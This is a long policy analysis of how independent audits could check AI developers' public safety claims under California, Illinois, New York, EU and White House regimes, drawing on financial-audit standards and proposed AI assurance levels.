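The limitations item is unusually specific. Suppose the developer in the biological example showed the auditor the scores but refused to release the transcripts. The auditor would have to record that gap if it was material. Readers of the report could then tell whether the auditor had tested the claim or accepted the company's figures. But the report goes only to the company, and AB 1405 does not require the company to publish it or give it to the state.

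The law lets other statutes or the contract set the audit's scope. It does not require an auditor to read system cards or compare public claims with internal evidence, so a company could commission an audit of its approval process alone. The auditor would then report whether staff followed that process, and might never examine the system card.

California requires auditors to keep the documentation behind their results for at least ten years. An Illinois developer can restrict note-taking and copying, so the contract for a single audit meant to serve both states would have to let the auditor keep enough material to satisfy the California rule. Licensed accountants can meet the report requirements through their own professional standards instead, provided the report covers the same subjects.

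California may still make audits compulsory. On November 18, 2026, Newsom released recommendations under which the state would set baseline safety standards and require companies to undergo independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment (Random Lengths News, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, 2026). The state would also expand incident reporting and could order a dangerous model shut down in an emergency. *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) describes the package as recommendations for legislation aimed at closing a gap in federal oversight. Newsom has also ordered state agencies to speed up work on SB 813 and AB 1405. The legislature could adopt the testing requirement without amending SB 813, because Section 8898.4 describes only what SB 813 itself requires and does not bar another law from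 making audits compulsory.

### The EU: fuller documents for a regulator

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk". By default, that category includes any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the California and Illinois definitions. Providers can show they meet these duties by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing the code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta declined. A company that does not follow the code must show the Commission in another way that it meets the duties.

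Under the Safety and Security chapter, each signatory writes a Safety and Security Framework and gives an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models. At least once a year, the signatory must itself review whether the framework is still adequate and whether it has complied with it, recording any lapses and the reasons for them.

The Safety and Security Model Report covers an individual model, and the AI Office normally receives it by the time the provider places the model on the EU market. In the report, the provider describes the model, gives detailed reasons for judging the risks acceptable, states the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold, and documents its evaluations and protections. The provider may withhold passages from the AI Office only where national security law requires it.

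The code also calls for at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the AI Office asks. In the biological example, outsiders get a summary of the result under SB 53, whereas the AI Office gets the argument for it and some of what the model wrote. Five answers are too few to confirm a score from several hundred questions, but they might show that the questions were too easy or that the grader marked a dangerous answer as harmless.

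Signatories commit to having qualified independent evaluators test each model, unless the model is similarly safe to or safer than one already shown to be acceptable, or an adequate search finds no qualified evaluators. The provider includes any available reports from the evaluators in its Model Report. If no independent evaluator tested the model, the provider must explain which exception applies. The code does not require the evaluators to check the provider's account against its internal records, but the AI Office can compare their reports with that account and ask about any disagreement.

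The AI Act gives the Commission the means to go further. It may demand documents and other information, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and request access to the source code. Under the act's timetable, these enforcement powers began in August 2026, with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. All of this is discretionary, and the Commission has no duty to verify every Model Report. (The EU does require yearly independent audits of the largest online platforms, under a different law.)

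The public gets much less, because signatories publish only summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports, and only where this is needed to assess or reduce systemic risks. They may also remove sensitive commercial information. A researcher outside the AI Office could not tell whether a summary was faithful to the original.

The full Model Report could also help auditors outside the EU. An Illinois auditor has a strong argument that the report is reasonably necessary for an audit when it covers the same tests as the developer's transparency report. By comparing the two, the auditor could find, without rerunning any tests, that the company had described a biological result as borderline to the AI Office but as comfortably safe to the public.

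### The White House accord

President Donald Trump and executives from Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* gives its formal title as "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that the accord is one page long and voluntary.

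Each company promises four layers of control. It will monitor its models for dangerous capabilities and unintended hacking during training and deployment, and an internal team will make sure the monitoring works. An outsider will also assess whether the monitoring works, and an independent committee of the board will receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

In the text quoted by The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), each company commits to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", who is to judge independently whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended".

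The word "or" appears to let a company satisfy the clause in either of two ways. It could hire a firm to examine its records and interview its staff, or it could hire a testing group to probe the model from outside without reading any records.

The company also sets the standard for "as intended", so an auditor needs some internal document, such as a design specification or a monitoring policy, to know what the company intended. A biological filter designed to catch half of all dangerous requests is operating as intended if it catches half. The clause does not mention the safety framework or the system card, so an auditor could find every control in working order without checking whether the developer described those controls accurately to the public.

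The accord does not set up a common, government-appointed auditor or specify a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The companies will meet regularly to agree on standards and best practices. Under the quoted clauses, the outside reviewer's findings go to the board committee, with no mention of publication. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, welcomed the audits, saying they should give people more confidence in the technology, but people outside the companies will have little new basis for that confidence unless the companies choose to release the results.

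Still, an auditor who assesses the controls would see much of the evidence needed to check public claims about them, so a company could have the same firm do both jobs with fairly little extra work. The accord also leaves open the possibility of turning its steps into law.

### Federal bills

Congress had not passed an audit requirement by late November 2026. In *United States*, an overview from the law firm Baker McKenzie, Tam describes several bipartisan proposals that would require independent audits, incident reporting, evaluations before deployment, or ways to suspend dangerous systems, but none had become law. Tam also describes Connecticut's narrower approach, which is based on internal channels for reporting risk and protection for whistleblowers.

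One of the federal bills is the FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican. It would embed outside evaluators in AI companies, and OpenAI supports it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). Embedded evaluators could be present when a bad result came in, so they would be well placed to notice if a system card left it out. Whether they could act on the omission would depend on their access to records and freedom to report what they found.

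Bogen, who runs the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, doubts that access alone is enough. She argues that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", and cites the limits of third-party checks in finance and aviation. Her point also applies to document audits, because finding a false statement in a system card achieves little if the company can leave the card online unchanged.

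### The regimes compared

| Regime and document | Public or confidential | Outside reviewer | Duty to verify against internal evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53: safety framework and transparency report | Public, with permitted redactions | None assigned; the Attorney General may investigate | No |
| SB 53: incident reports and internal-use summaries | Confidential | California Office of Emergency Services | No |
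| RAISE Act: framework and model disclosures | Public, with permitted redactions | New office in the Department of Financial Services | No independent audit |
| RAISE Act: incident reports | Sent to the state | The same office | No independent audit |
| SB 813: yearly report by a designated reviewer on its own methods | Sent to the agency and the legislature | Government Operations Agency | No; developers need not hire a reviewer |
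| AB 1405: audit report | Given to the developer, with no duty to publish | Registered auditor, from 2029 | Only within the scope of an audit that someone commissions or another law requires |
| EU code: Safety and Security Framework | Full text confidential; summary published where needed | AI Office | No, but the Commission may investigate |
| EU code: Safety and Security Model Report | Full text confidential; summary published where needed | AI Office; external evaluators test the model | No, but the Commission may investigate |
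| White House accord: no document named | Findings go to a board committee | External auditor or evaluator | Voluntary promise to assess controls, not public claims |

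## Must the auditor also check blog posts, launch materials and executives' statements?

Illinois, California and New York all forbid AI developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The bans apply equally to podcast interviews and system cards. Only Illinois also requires an audit, and the auditor must check compliance with Section 10, which contains the ban. Under that wording, the audit covers blog posts, launch pages and executives' public remarks, though the auditor need not examine them all equally closely.

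### The bans and the good-faith exception

Illinois, California and New York prohibit misleading safety statements in almost the same words. Section 10(f) of the Illinois law prohibits every frontier developer from making a materially false or misleading statement about the catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not mislead people about whether it has implemented and complied with its safety framework. California's ban is in subdivision (e) of *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, which contains the main duties of SB 53. New York's is in the State Senate bill that rewrote the RAISE Act.

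The bans cover only those subjects, so a company that exaggerates its model's coding speed does not break them, although ordinary consumer-protection law might apply. Falsely claiming to screen all traffic for biological-weapons requests probably breaks them.

A developer has a defense if the statement was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. Suppose a developer announces that its model failed at all 200 dangerous tasks in a test, and a week later an engineer discovers that a software fault had cut the model's answers short. The announcement was false, but the developer probably did not break the law. If the engineer had reported the fault before the announcement, the defense would be much weaker.

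California's legislators added this exception late. A September 2025 Assembly committee analysis lists it among the amendments that narrowed SB 53, along with a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. New York set the same maximum penalties as Illinois. Both states' penalty provisions mention only large developers, so it is unclear what penalty a smaller developer would face for breaking the ban.

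### Why the Illinois audit seems to include informal statements

Blog posts arguably fall within the audit because the auditor must check compliance with "the requirements of this Section", which include the ban in Section 10(f). That ban applies to any "statement" on the listed subjects and is not limited to the framework, the transparency report or any other kind of document.

Other parts of the act suggest that the drafters chose the word deliberately. Section 10(g), on redactions, refers to "documents" that a developer publishes to comply with the section. Section 25 lists failing to publish a compliant document and making a forbidden statement as separate violations. If the ban covered only the required documents, the two violations would largely overlap.

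According to the National Law Review, the earlier version of New York's RAISE Act prohibited developers from knowingly making false or materially misleading statements or omissions "in documents produced under the Act". That wording would usually not have covered a blog post. The legislature later replaced it with the broader ban that California and Illinois use.

California also considered a narrower audit. An Assembly analysis of an earlier draft of SB 53 describes annual audits, starting in 2030, of developers' compliance "with their own safety protocols". Under that wording, an auditor would have had no reason to check a blog post unless the protocols covered it. These comparisons show only that narrower wording was available, and the text Illinois legislators passed is stronger evidence of what they intended.

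### The case for limiting the audit to framework duties

In an alert written before the governor signed the bill, the law firm Akerman described the audit as a check on whether developers are "actually adhering to their stated protocols". On that reading, auditors would check whether staff followed the framework, and an executive's press interview would matter only as background. But Akerman also wrote that auditors would check "compliance with the Act", which is far broader. It did not discuss whether the audit covers the ban on false statements.

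The required contents of the audit report better support the narrow reading. These include an assessment of internal controls and recommendations on "policies and processes for ensuring compliance", which suggest a review of procedures. The act does not require the auditor to collect or sample public statements.

None of this removes Section 10(f) from the audit. The act doesn't tell auditors how to check the other duties in Section 10 either. A company can also have procedures for public statements, and an auditor could ask who checks the safety claims in a blog post against the test results before publication. If the marketing team can describe safeguards without consulting the people who run them, the company has a weak control, even if every post so far has been accurate.

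A more practical objection is that no auditor could certify that everything a company says is true. A large developer publishes posts, videos and product pages all year, while its executives give interviews and its employees write on social media. But under the act, the question is whether the developer has "substantially complied", and auditors in other fields routinely draw conclusions from samples. An auditor could examine how the company approves its statements, test the most important ones and check a selection of the rest.

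The good-faith exception also makes the auditor's job harder, because it is easier to establish that a statement was false than whether it was reasonable when the company made it. The Attorney General, and ultimately a court, would decide whether the company broke the law, but the auditor could still report that the statement conflicted with the records, who knew about the conflict, and when. That would give officials most of what they needed, although the auditor would still have to reach a view on substantial compliance.

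The act also leaves open whose statements count as the developer's. A chief executive who describes the company's safeguards on television probably speaks for the company. An engineer's personal post probably doesn't count, unless the company asked for it or repeated it. Many cases between these two are harder to decide, such as a head of research answering questions at a conference.

On balance, the wider reading is better. It follows the words of Sections 10(d) and 10(f), and the practical objections mostly concern how much work the auditor should do.

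### How financial auditors treat the same problem

A company's annual report often includes unaudited material, such as a chairman's letter and charts, alongside the financial statements. Financial auditors call this material "other information". They read it for conflicts with what they know, but do not certify it.

The international rules are in the IAASB's *ISA 720 (Revised), The Auditor’s Responsibilities Relating to Other Information* (2015). The IAASB is the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board, which writes auditing standards for use in many countries. Its standard requires the auditor to do three things while reading:

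- compare selected figures and other items with the financial statements
- consider whether the text conflicts with what the auditor learned during the audit
- stay alert for signs that anything else in it is materially wrong

The auditor does not have to gather extra evidence for this. Suppose a chairman writes in a letter that the company "has no significant legal disputes", and the auditor has just read a file about a large lawsuit. The auditor must discuss the conflict with management and, if necessary, do more work to find out whether the mistake is in the letter, the accounts, or the auditor's understanding of the company.

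If the letter is wrong, the auditor asks management to correct it. If management refuses, the auditor goes to the people who oversee the company, usually the board. If they also refuse, the auditor can describe the error in the audit report or, where the law allows, resign. An auditor who receives the letter only after signing the report must instead try to bring any uncorrected error to readers' attention.

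An omission can count as an error. The IAASB gives the example of a company that claims to present the performance measures its managers use but leaves one out. An AI developer could mislead readers in the same way by listing the dangerous-capability tests its model passed and omitting one it failed.

The auditor's report on a listed company has a separate section on other information. In it, the auditor states that the audit opinion does not cover this information and that the auditor gives no assurance on it. The auditor then either describes an uncorrected error or states that there is nothing to report.

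The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of US public companies, has similar rules. Under its *AS 2710 ARM Amendment*, the auditor should read the other information and consider whether it, or the way the company presents it, is materially inconsistent with the financial statements, but has no duty to corroborate it. The board explains in a footnote to *AS 2710* that just reading other information is not enough to support an opinion on it. If the auditor still concludes, after talking to the client, that there is a material factual error, the auditor should notify the client and its audit committee in writing and consider getting legal advice.

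### Which documents the financial standards cover

Whether either standard covers a text depends on where it appears. ISA 720 applies to the annual report, which can be one document or several that together serve that purpose. AS 2710 applies to documents that contain the audited financial statements. The PCAOB's *AT Section 101 paragraph 91*, as it stood before the end of 2016, lists the documents covered in a related kind of engagement: annual reports to investors, charities' public annual reports, annual reports filed under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, and other documents that the practitioner examines at the client's request.

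| Material | ISA 720 | AS 2710 |
|---|---|---|
| Chairman's statement or management commentary in the annual report | Included | Included if it is in the document with the audited statements |
| Ordinary press release | Left out, because it is not part of the annual report | Left out when it is merely on the same website as the audited statements |
| Preliminary announcement of financial results | Expressly left out | Outside unless it is in a document with the audited statements |
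| Prospectus or other securities offering document | Expressly left out | Predecessor standard left out registration statements under the Securities Act of 1933 |
| Separate sustainability or human rights report | Usually left out | Outside unless it is in a document with the audited statements |
| Product information on the company's website | Left out unless it is part of the annual report | Left out |

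The website rule comes from the PCAOB's *AI 20*, where "AI" stands for auditing interpretation. The board reasons that a website is a way to distribute information, not a "document", so AS 2710 does not require an auditor to read the press releases, product information and promotional material on a site, even if the audited accounts are on it too. A client can pay for separate work on that material under other standards. The 1933 Act exclusion appears in the PCAOB's *AU550 P3*, an archived note to the earlier standard. The note refers auditors to different procedures for filings under that Act.

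For US audits outside the PCAOB's rules, an older standard explicitly excluded press releases and cover letters, even when the company sent them out with the audited accounts, according to O'Reilly's *AU-C 720 Other Information in Documents Containing Audited Financial Statements*. The UK's Financial Reporting Council kept the limit to the annual report in its *ISA (UK) 720 (Revised May 2026)*.

These rules do not justify leaving an AI developer's blog out of an Illinois audit, though a developer might cite them, especially since the act requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards". Financial auditors can ignore most press releases because their standards cover only annual reports or documents with audited accounts, but section 10(f) has no such limit. The IAASB also recognizes that a law may give the auditor further duties concerning other information, as the Illinois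 act appears to do.

Reading for contradictions, as financial auditors do, is still useful for statements too vague to test. An auditor who has spent weeks with a developer's test results and meeting minutes can read a launch page quickly and may notice a contradiction that no outsider could. But reading alone cannot support a conclusion that the developer complied with the false-statement ban, for the reason the PCAOB gives in its footnote, so the auditor also needs to test at least some of the specific claims.

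### Should the scope be wide?

The best reason for a wide scope is that people rely on announcements. A customer deciding whether to use a new model is more likely to read the launch page than a system card of several hundred pages. Financial auditors have faced a similar issue. In its *Proposed International Standard on Auditing (ISA) 720 (Revised)* (2014), the IAASB noted that readers were placing notably more weight on the parts of annual reports outside the audited accounts.

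If the auditor checked only formal documents, a developer could also keep its boldest safety claims out of the audit by putting them in a blog post and publishing a cautious system card on the same day. This could happen even if nobody meant to deceive, because the communications team writes the post and the safety team writes the card. OpenAI's posts about Astra's cybersecurity risk show how much a blog can matter.

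The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) adds some evidence that companies' public messages can be unreliable. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, had seven experts grade nine companies on 37 indicators, using public material and company survey answers. One key finding is that leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI give the public reassuring messages that diverge from their companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation.

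This finding gives limited support for a wide audit because the reviewers did not compare executives' statements with internal test results. A company can also lobby against a safety bill without having said anything false about its models, and an auditor applying Section 10(f) would not look for that kind of hypocrisy. The index does give readers a reason not to take reassuring statements on trust, and an auditor with access to the records could check the factual ones.

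### Should it be narrow?

The most obvious objection is that each additional claim takes time to trace and that few people have the skill to judge a cyber or biological evaluation. Akerman reports that the Computer and Communications Industry Association, an industry group, warned that the state had no infrastructure, standards or qualified evaluators in place for audits, and feared "process for process's sake". The chief executive of Chamber of Progress, another industry group, called the system "all liability and no standards". Both were criticizing the audit requirement as a whole, but their concern is stronger if the auditor must also check hundreds of informal statements.

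Audit firms may also resist the extra work. EY (2018), one of the largest firms, opposed a US proposal to broaden auditors' responsibilities by adding the term "misstatement of the other information" to the standard for other information. That proposal concerned financial reports, with which firms have long experience, so they may be even more cautious about a chief executive's claims on loss-of-control risk.

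The workload is manageable if the auditor chooses carefully. Much of what a developer publishes has nothing to do with catastrophic risk. Many of the remaining statements repeat claims in a system card that the auditor is already testing, so they need only a check that the wording still matches. At the start of the audit, the developer could list the posts, launch pages and executive appearances that touched on the covered subjects, and the auditor could search public sources to see whether the list was reasonably complete. Auditors following ISA 720 do something similar when they agree with management on which documents make up the annual report.

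Vague and forward-looking statements are harder to audit. The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, but only if other major developers agree to stop too. Their proposals do not define what would start a pause, what would end it or who would decide, so an auditor could not show that either company had broken such a promise. But the auditor could check any claim about the present that came with it. For example, if a company promised to pause when its monitoring system detected a certain danger, the auditor could find out whether that system existed.

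The most serious objection is that checking informal statements could lead companies to make fewer of them. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* argues that California's ban encourages companies to avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all, including in interviews and posts on their websites. Executives can avoid making false statements by saying nothing, but if lawyers removed every frank sentence about danger from company blogs, the public would know less.

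The ban creates most of this incentive, and it exists in California without any audit. But an audit would make false statements more likely to be discovered, so it would probably make companies more cautious. The good-faith exception should help by protecting an honest estimate that later proves wrong. Companies must still publish the information that the law requires in a transparency report, but they can cut voluntary posts, which often contain more candid detail. An auditor should treat a prompt public correction as a sign of good faith.

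This risk is a good reason not to pick apart every offhand remark, but it doesn't justify exempting a false factual claim just because it appeared in a blog post.

### Sorting five sample statements

A sensible rule is to sort statements by what they claim rather than where they appear. The auditor should fully test specific factual claims about catastrophic risk, its management or the framework, starting with those that matter most to readers. The auditor need only read predictions, opinions and vague claims on the same subjects for inconsistencies with what it already knows. Everything else falls outside the audit, unless the framework contains a promise about it.

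The five statements below are invented, and so is the company that makes them.

1. *System card: "The model scored 31 percent on our biological-weapons test, below our threshold of 50 percent."* Full testing. A large developer must summarize such results in its transparency report, and the company's records should show the score, the threshold and which version of the model took the test.

2. *Blog post: "Every request to the model passes through our biological-weapons filter."* Full testing. No law requires this post, but the sentence makes a specific claim about how the company manages catastrophic risk. If the company has exempted some trusted customers, the claim is false, and the auditor must judge whether the exemption is large enough to be material.

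3. *Launch page: "Our safest model yet."* Reading for inconsistency. "Safest" might refer to weapons, or only to how rarely the model insults people, and no single record could prove it. But if the auditor knows that the new model gives more help with biological weapons than the old one, the auditor should ask the company to correct or explain the phrase.

4. *Launch page: "Writes working code in half the time."* Exclusion. The claim is about performance. If the company also cited its coding results in the system card as evidence of low cyber risk, the auditor would test them there.

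5. *Chief executive on a podcast: "We would never ship a model our safety team wasn't comfortable with."* Reading for inconsistency. The remark is partly a promise, and "comfortable" could mean many things. An auditor who has seen minutes in which the safety team objected to the latest release should still raise the conflict. If the chief executive had said, "The safety team signed off on every model we released this year," the auditor should test the claim fully, because the approval records would show whether it was true.

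## What internal evidence are the public documents checked against?

Suppose a company claims in a blog post that every request to its model passes through a biological-weapons filter. The company may have a written policy requiring this, a diagram of the filter, engineers who maintain it, and a log of every request. An auditor could ask for any of these, but the policy establishes only what the company meant to do, while the log comes close to establishing what happened. The log is also far more sensitive than the policy, and the most convincing evidence tends to be the riskiest to share.

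### Four kinds of information

Homewood and colleagues divide the material a reviewer might examine into structural, procedural, operational and technical information. Roughly, these cover how a company intends to govern itself, the procedures it has set up, what its staff do day to day, and its models and computer systems.

Structural information includes organization charts, board minutes, interviews with senior executives, and written representations (signed statements in which managers vouch for facts). It takes little effort to provide because senior staff can handle most requests, largely with existing documents. An auditor can use it to confirm that a safety committee exists or that the board received a risk report before a launch, but not to confirm a test score. Homewood and colleagues also count system cards, blog posts and other public outputs as structural information. An auditor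 who reviewed only structural information would therefore mostly be comparing the company's public statements with each other and with the company's own description of how it is organized.

Procedural information consists of written procedures, internal reports on experiments and incidents, system documentation, approval emails and request tickets. If a system card gives a score of 31 percent on a biological-weapons test and a threshold of 50 percent, the internal report should contain the same score. Earlier drafts of the test procedure might show whether the company chose the threshold before or after it saw the result. A match between the report and the card establishes only that the company was consistent, because an error in scoring the test would appear in both documents.

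*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) uses the same four categories. Internal auditors work for the company but report to its board, so they can usually see more than outsiders. The paper distinguishes between finding that a control (any measure that reduces a risk) is well designed and finding that it works in practice. Procedural documents are enough to judge the design, but auditors need to see what people actually do to judge whether the control works. The paper cites audits of Boeing's 737 MAX, which found that staff systematically failed to follow documented procedures.

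Auditors check the public documents against operational information. This includes interviews with ordinary staff, message threads about urgent problems, meetings that the auditor sits in on, and walkthroughs, in which the auditor follows a piece of work from start to finish. Auditors can also question outsiders. If a developer reports that an independent group tested its model before release, the auditor can ask the group, and few checks are easier. Operational information is much weaker evidence of what a model can do, because an engineer may sincerely believe that a filter catches everything and be wrong.

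Technical information includes raw test results, system logs, monitoring dashboards and access to the model. Model access ranges from sending requests through a released model's API (the interface that outside software uses), which anyone can do, to access to the model weights, which is the most restricted. An auditor needs technical records to check whether every request passed through the filter. But these records rarely show who knew about a bad result or why the company launched anyway, so the auditor also needs the emails and the minutes.

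An auditor would start from a public claim and look for the internal record that could disprove it. The claims below are invented examples.

| Public claim | Evidence that could confirm it | Evidence that is too weak alone |
|---|---|---|
| "Our board reviews catastrophic risk every quarter." | Board minutes and the papers the board received (structural) | The framework's description of the board's role |
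| "Our head of safety approved the release." | The dated approval email or ticket (procedural) | A manager's signed statement, written months later |
| "Outside experts tested the model for three weeks." | The experts' own account of their dates and access (operational) | The contract with the experts |
| "The model we released is the model we tested." | Matching digital fingerprints of the two versions (technical) | A release checklist with the box ticked |
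| "We had no serious safety incidents this year." | Monitoring alerts, incident tickets and staff interviews (technical, procedural and operational) | An empty incident register |

The boundaries between the categories are loose. Homewood and colleagues mention logs when they discuss procedural information but list system logs as technical. Gomez and colleagues classify red-teaming reports, which describe testers' attempts to make a model misbehave, as operational, but they classify the results of dangerous-capability tests as technical. An audit contract should therefore name the records the auditor will see. If it listed only "procedural information", the developer and the auditor could disagree about whether that included the logs.

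### How much a review could include

Homewood and colleagues offer companies three options. In the minimalist review, the reviewer sees only structural information. The "more ambitious" version adds procedural information and a selection of operational sources, such as staff interviews. In the comprehensive version, the reviewer uses all four kinds, although the company may still exempt sources it considers especially sensitive or costly.

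A company would choose the first option if it cares most about preventing leaks, the second if it gives equal weight to preventing leaks and reaching confident findings, and the third if it puts confident findings first or has found ways to reduce the security risk. The authors think the first two are feasible for a leading developer's first review.

If reviewers see only structural information, hiring a specialist AI testing firm has little point, since an accounting firm can read meeting minutes and organization charts just as well. A detailed list of controls would also be of little use, because checking whether each one is in place usually takes more specific evidence.

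These options were written for voluntary reviews. In Illinois, where the auditor has a statutory right to the materials reasonably necessary for the audit, a developer could not insist on the minimalist option. That option would also be a poor choice for a voluntary review meant to check public claims, because most of the important claims in a system card concern test results and safeguards, and structural records contain little about either. The second option is a reasonable minimum for checking whether a company followed its procedures. To verify a score or a filter's coverage, the auditor needs at least some technical records.

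Gomez and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from auditing standards. An auditor who gives "reasonable assurance" needs sufficient and appropriate evidence. With less access, the auditor can offer only "limited assurance" and should explain how the missing evidence affects the conclusions.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

The AI Assurance Levels proposed in January 2026 are based on time and method as well as access. Each level includes the access of the levels below it.

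| Level | Duration | Access | Example of a conclusion | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | A few weeks to a few months | API access to several versions of a system, with safety filters on and off; an organization chart; signed management statements; a limited amount of internal information about that system | Testing found no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any intentional concealment |
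| 2: moderate | At least several months | Samples of training and testing logs; records of computing use; full safety arguments; past incidents; interviews across several teams | The auditor reproduced the company's tests, and the company followed its release process for this model | Problems in areas outside the sample; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| 3: high | Several years | The internal workings of every model; relevant internal messages; authority to examine any system, process or decision | The company carried out no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Deception that involves tampered monitoring systems or collusion between several parties |
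| 4: very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs throughout the company; several independent audit teams; short-notice inspections | The company is keeping to agreed restrictions, even if it is trying hard to cheat | Completely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

The largest practical difference is between levels 1 and 2. At level 2, the auditor relies mainly on evidence it gathers directly rather than on the company's statements, and can detect sloppy safety practices or a company that reported only its favorable test results. The auditor also checks that the model it examines is the one customers use.

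The levels do not correspond neatly to the four kinds of information. A level 1 auditor has technical access to the model but sees little of the company beyond its organization chart and signed statements. That auditor could confirm that the biological filter blocks attacks on a test account without knowing whether the company had switched it off for some customers.

The proposal recommends level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. It very roughly estimates the cost at $300,000 to $600,000 for a level 1 audit, $1 million or more for level 2, and several million dollars a year for levels 3 and 4. It forecast that level 2 would become practical by mid-2026 if companies and auditors invested in standard methods and ways to protect trade secrets. It says levels 3 and 4 might follow in early and late 2027, but that both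 dates are uncertain and depend on large investments starting soon.

An annual finding that a company "substantially complied" with the Illinois law seems to need something close to a level 2 audit, because a level 1 audit can't support a finding about the conduct of a whole company.

### Why the company's own records may mislead

An auditor receives most documents from someone at the company who found them and judged them relevant. This selection can mislead the auditor even if that person is honest. For example, an auditor who asks for "the biological evaluation" of a model might receive the final report but not an earlier run, saved in a researcher's folder under another name, in which the model was given better prompts and scored above the threshold.

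Records also disappear for ordinary reasons. In a sample audit finding by Gomez and colleagues, a company's standard deletion schedule had removed key conversation data before anyone investigated an incident. Homewood and colleagues warn that employees who expect a reviewer to read their messages may move sensitive discussions to channels that keep no records.

Selection can also affect which systems the auditor sees. Developers typically run many models at once, including research models, previews for business partners and versions adapted for particular customers. An auditor who examines only the flagship product might correctly conclude that it is well controlled and learn nothing about a riskier model that employees use every day.

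One remedy is for the auditor to choose what to examine. The auditor can request a list of every test performed on the model and pick from it, instead of asking for the final report, and can also take random samples of logs. Records of computing use can help reveal unlisted models, because a large training run uses a lot of computing power and the auditor can ask what it was for. This accounting is technically difficult, though, and the auditor will probably have to trust the company's figures in audits at the lower assurance levels.

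Interviews can reveal things the auditor did not know to ask for. Homewood and colleagues cite research in which employees told reviewers about problems they had not shared with upper management. But employees also hold back, and may do so because they fear retaliation, doubt that speaking up will change anything, or worry about breaching a confidentiality agreement. Evidence that the company knew of a danger and did nothing could also be used against it in a negligence case. When everyone stands to gain from a launch or a higher valuation, a whole team may stay quiet.

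Private interviews, anonymous surveys and a clear explanation of what confidentiality agreements allow should help. Homewood and colleagues also suggest bonuses for compliance and penalties for noncompliance. That could backfire in an audit, because an employee whose bonus depends on a clean result has another reason not to mention a problem.

An auditor with direct access to a system depends less on anyone's account of it. The auditor can send the model requests that the company has not seen, and can watch the monitoring dashboard while doing so. But these tests cover only the current system. A filter that works in November may have been off in March, and to find out, the auditor has to rely on logs and people's memories.

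Whistleblower reports are most useful for showing the auditor where to look. According to Latham & Watkins, the Illinois law forbids retaliation against employees whose work covers the risk of critical safety incidents for telling the authorities about a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger to public safety from catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting process and send monthly updates on the investigation to the person who made the report. An auditor who can read these reports could compare them with the company's public claims. One employee's accusation does not prove that a claim was false, but it may identify the folder or meeting where the evidence is. It is less clear whether the law protects an employee who goes to the auditor instead of the authorities, so companies that want frank interviews should promise this protection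 themselves.

### Security, trade secrets and staff time

Developers have good reasons not to open everything to outsiders. Someone who stole a model's weights could run it without the company's safeguards. A document explaining exactly how a filter works could help an attacker get around it, and even a leaked release date has commercial value. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. These incidents show that the risk is real, but the figure covers all third parties, so it is weak evidence of how often auditors are to blame. Reviewers may also find security weaknesses that the company had missed, a benefit that Homewood and colleagues think may outweigh the added risk.

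Most of the proposed remedies limit how an auditor handles material. A company can vet reviewers as it vets new employees, give each one access only to the files needed for their part of the work, and log which files they open. It can also keep sensitive papers in an on-site reading room, where reviewers check documents in and out and staff escort visitors.

For digital material, Gomez and colleagues describe a "clean room", an isolated computer environment in which auditors can examine files but cannot export them. The company disables the clipboard, external drives and screen capture, and logs everything the auditors do. Only technical specialists would need to enter it, while general auditors could read policies and governance records through the company's ordinary systems. For the most sensitive items, such as the encryption keys that protect model weights, auditors might have to work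 in a secure facility at the developer's headquarters. The company can also limit how long access lasts and how many requests an auditor may send to a model. OpenAI did this when it let Apollo Research, an AI testing organization, inspect the hidden reasoning of two of its models.

If managers can see logs of which files an auditor opens, they can tell what the auditor suspects and prepare an explanation or warn the people concerned. The proposal behind the assurance levels recommends test environments that the company cannot observe or influence, which is hard to reconcile with logging everything the auditor does. A reasonable compromise would be for a security team with no role in the audit to hold the logs and open them only if it suspects a leak.

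Secure areas built into computer chips may eventually make some of this easier by letting each side protect its own secrets during a test. As of the January 2026 proposal, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute had tried this only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

Trade secrets are a further concern when one auditor works for several rival developers. Confidentiality agreements and liability for breaches offer some protection. In mergers, firms use "clean teams", whose members may see a competitor's secrets but take no part in decisions where those secrets would be useful. An audit firm could similarly assign different people to competing clients.

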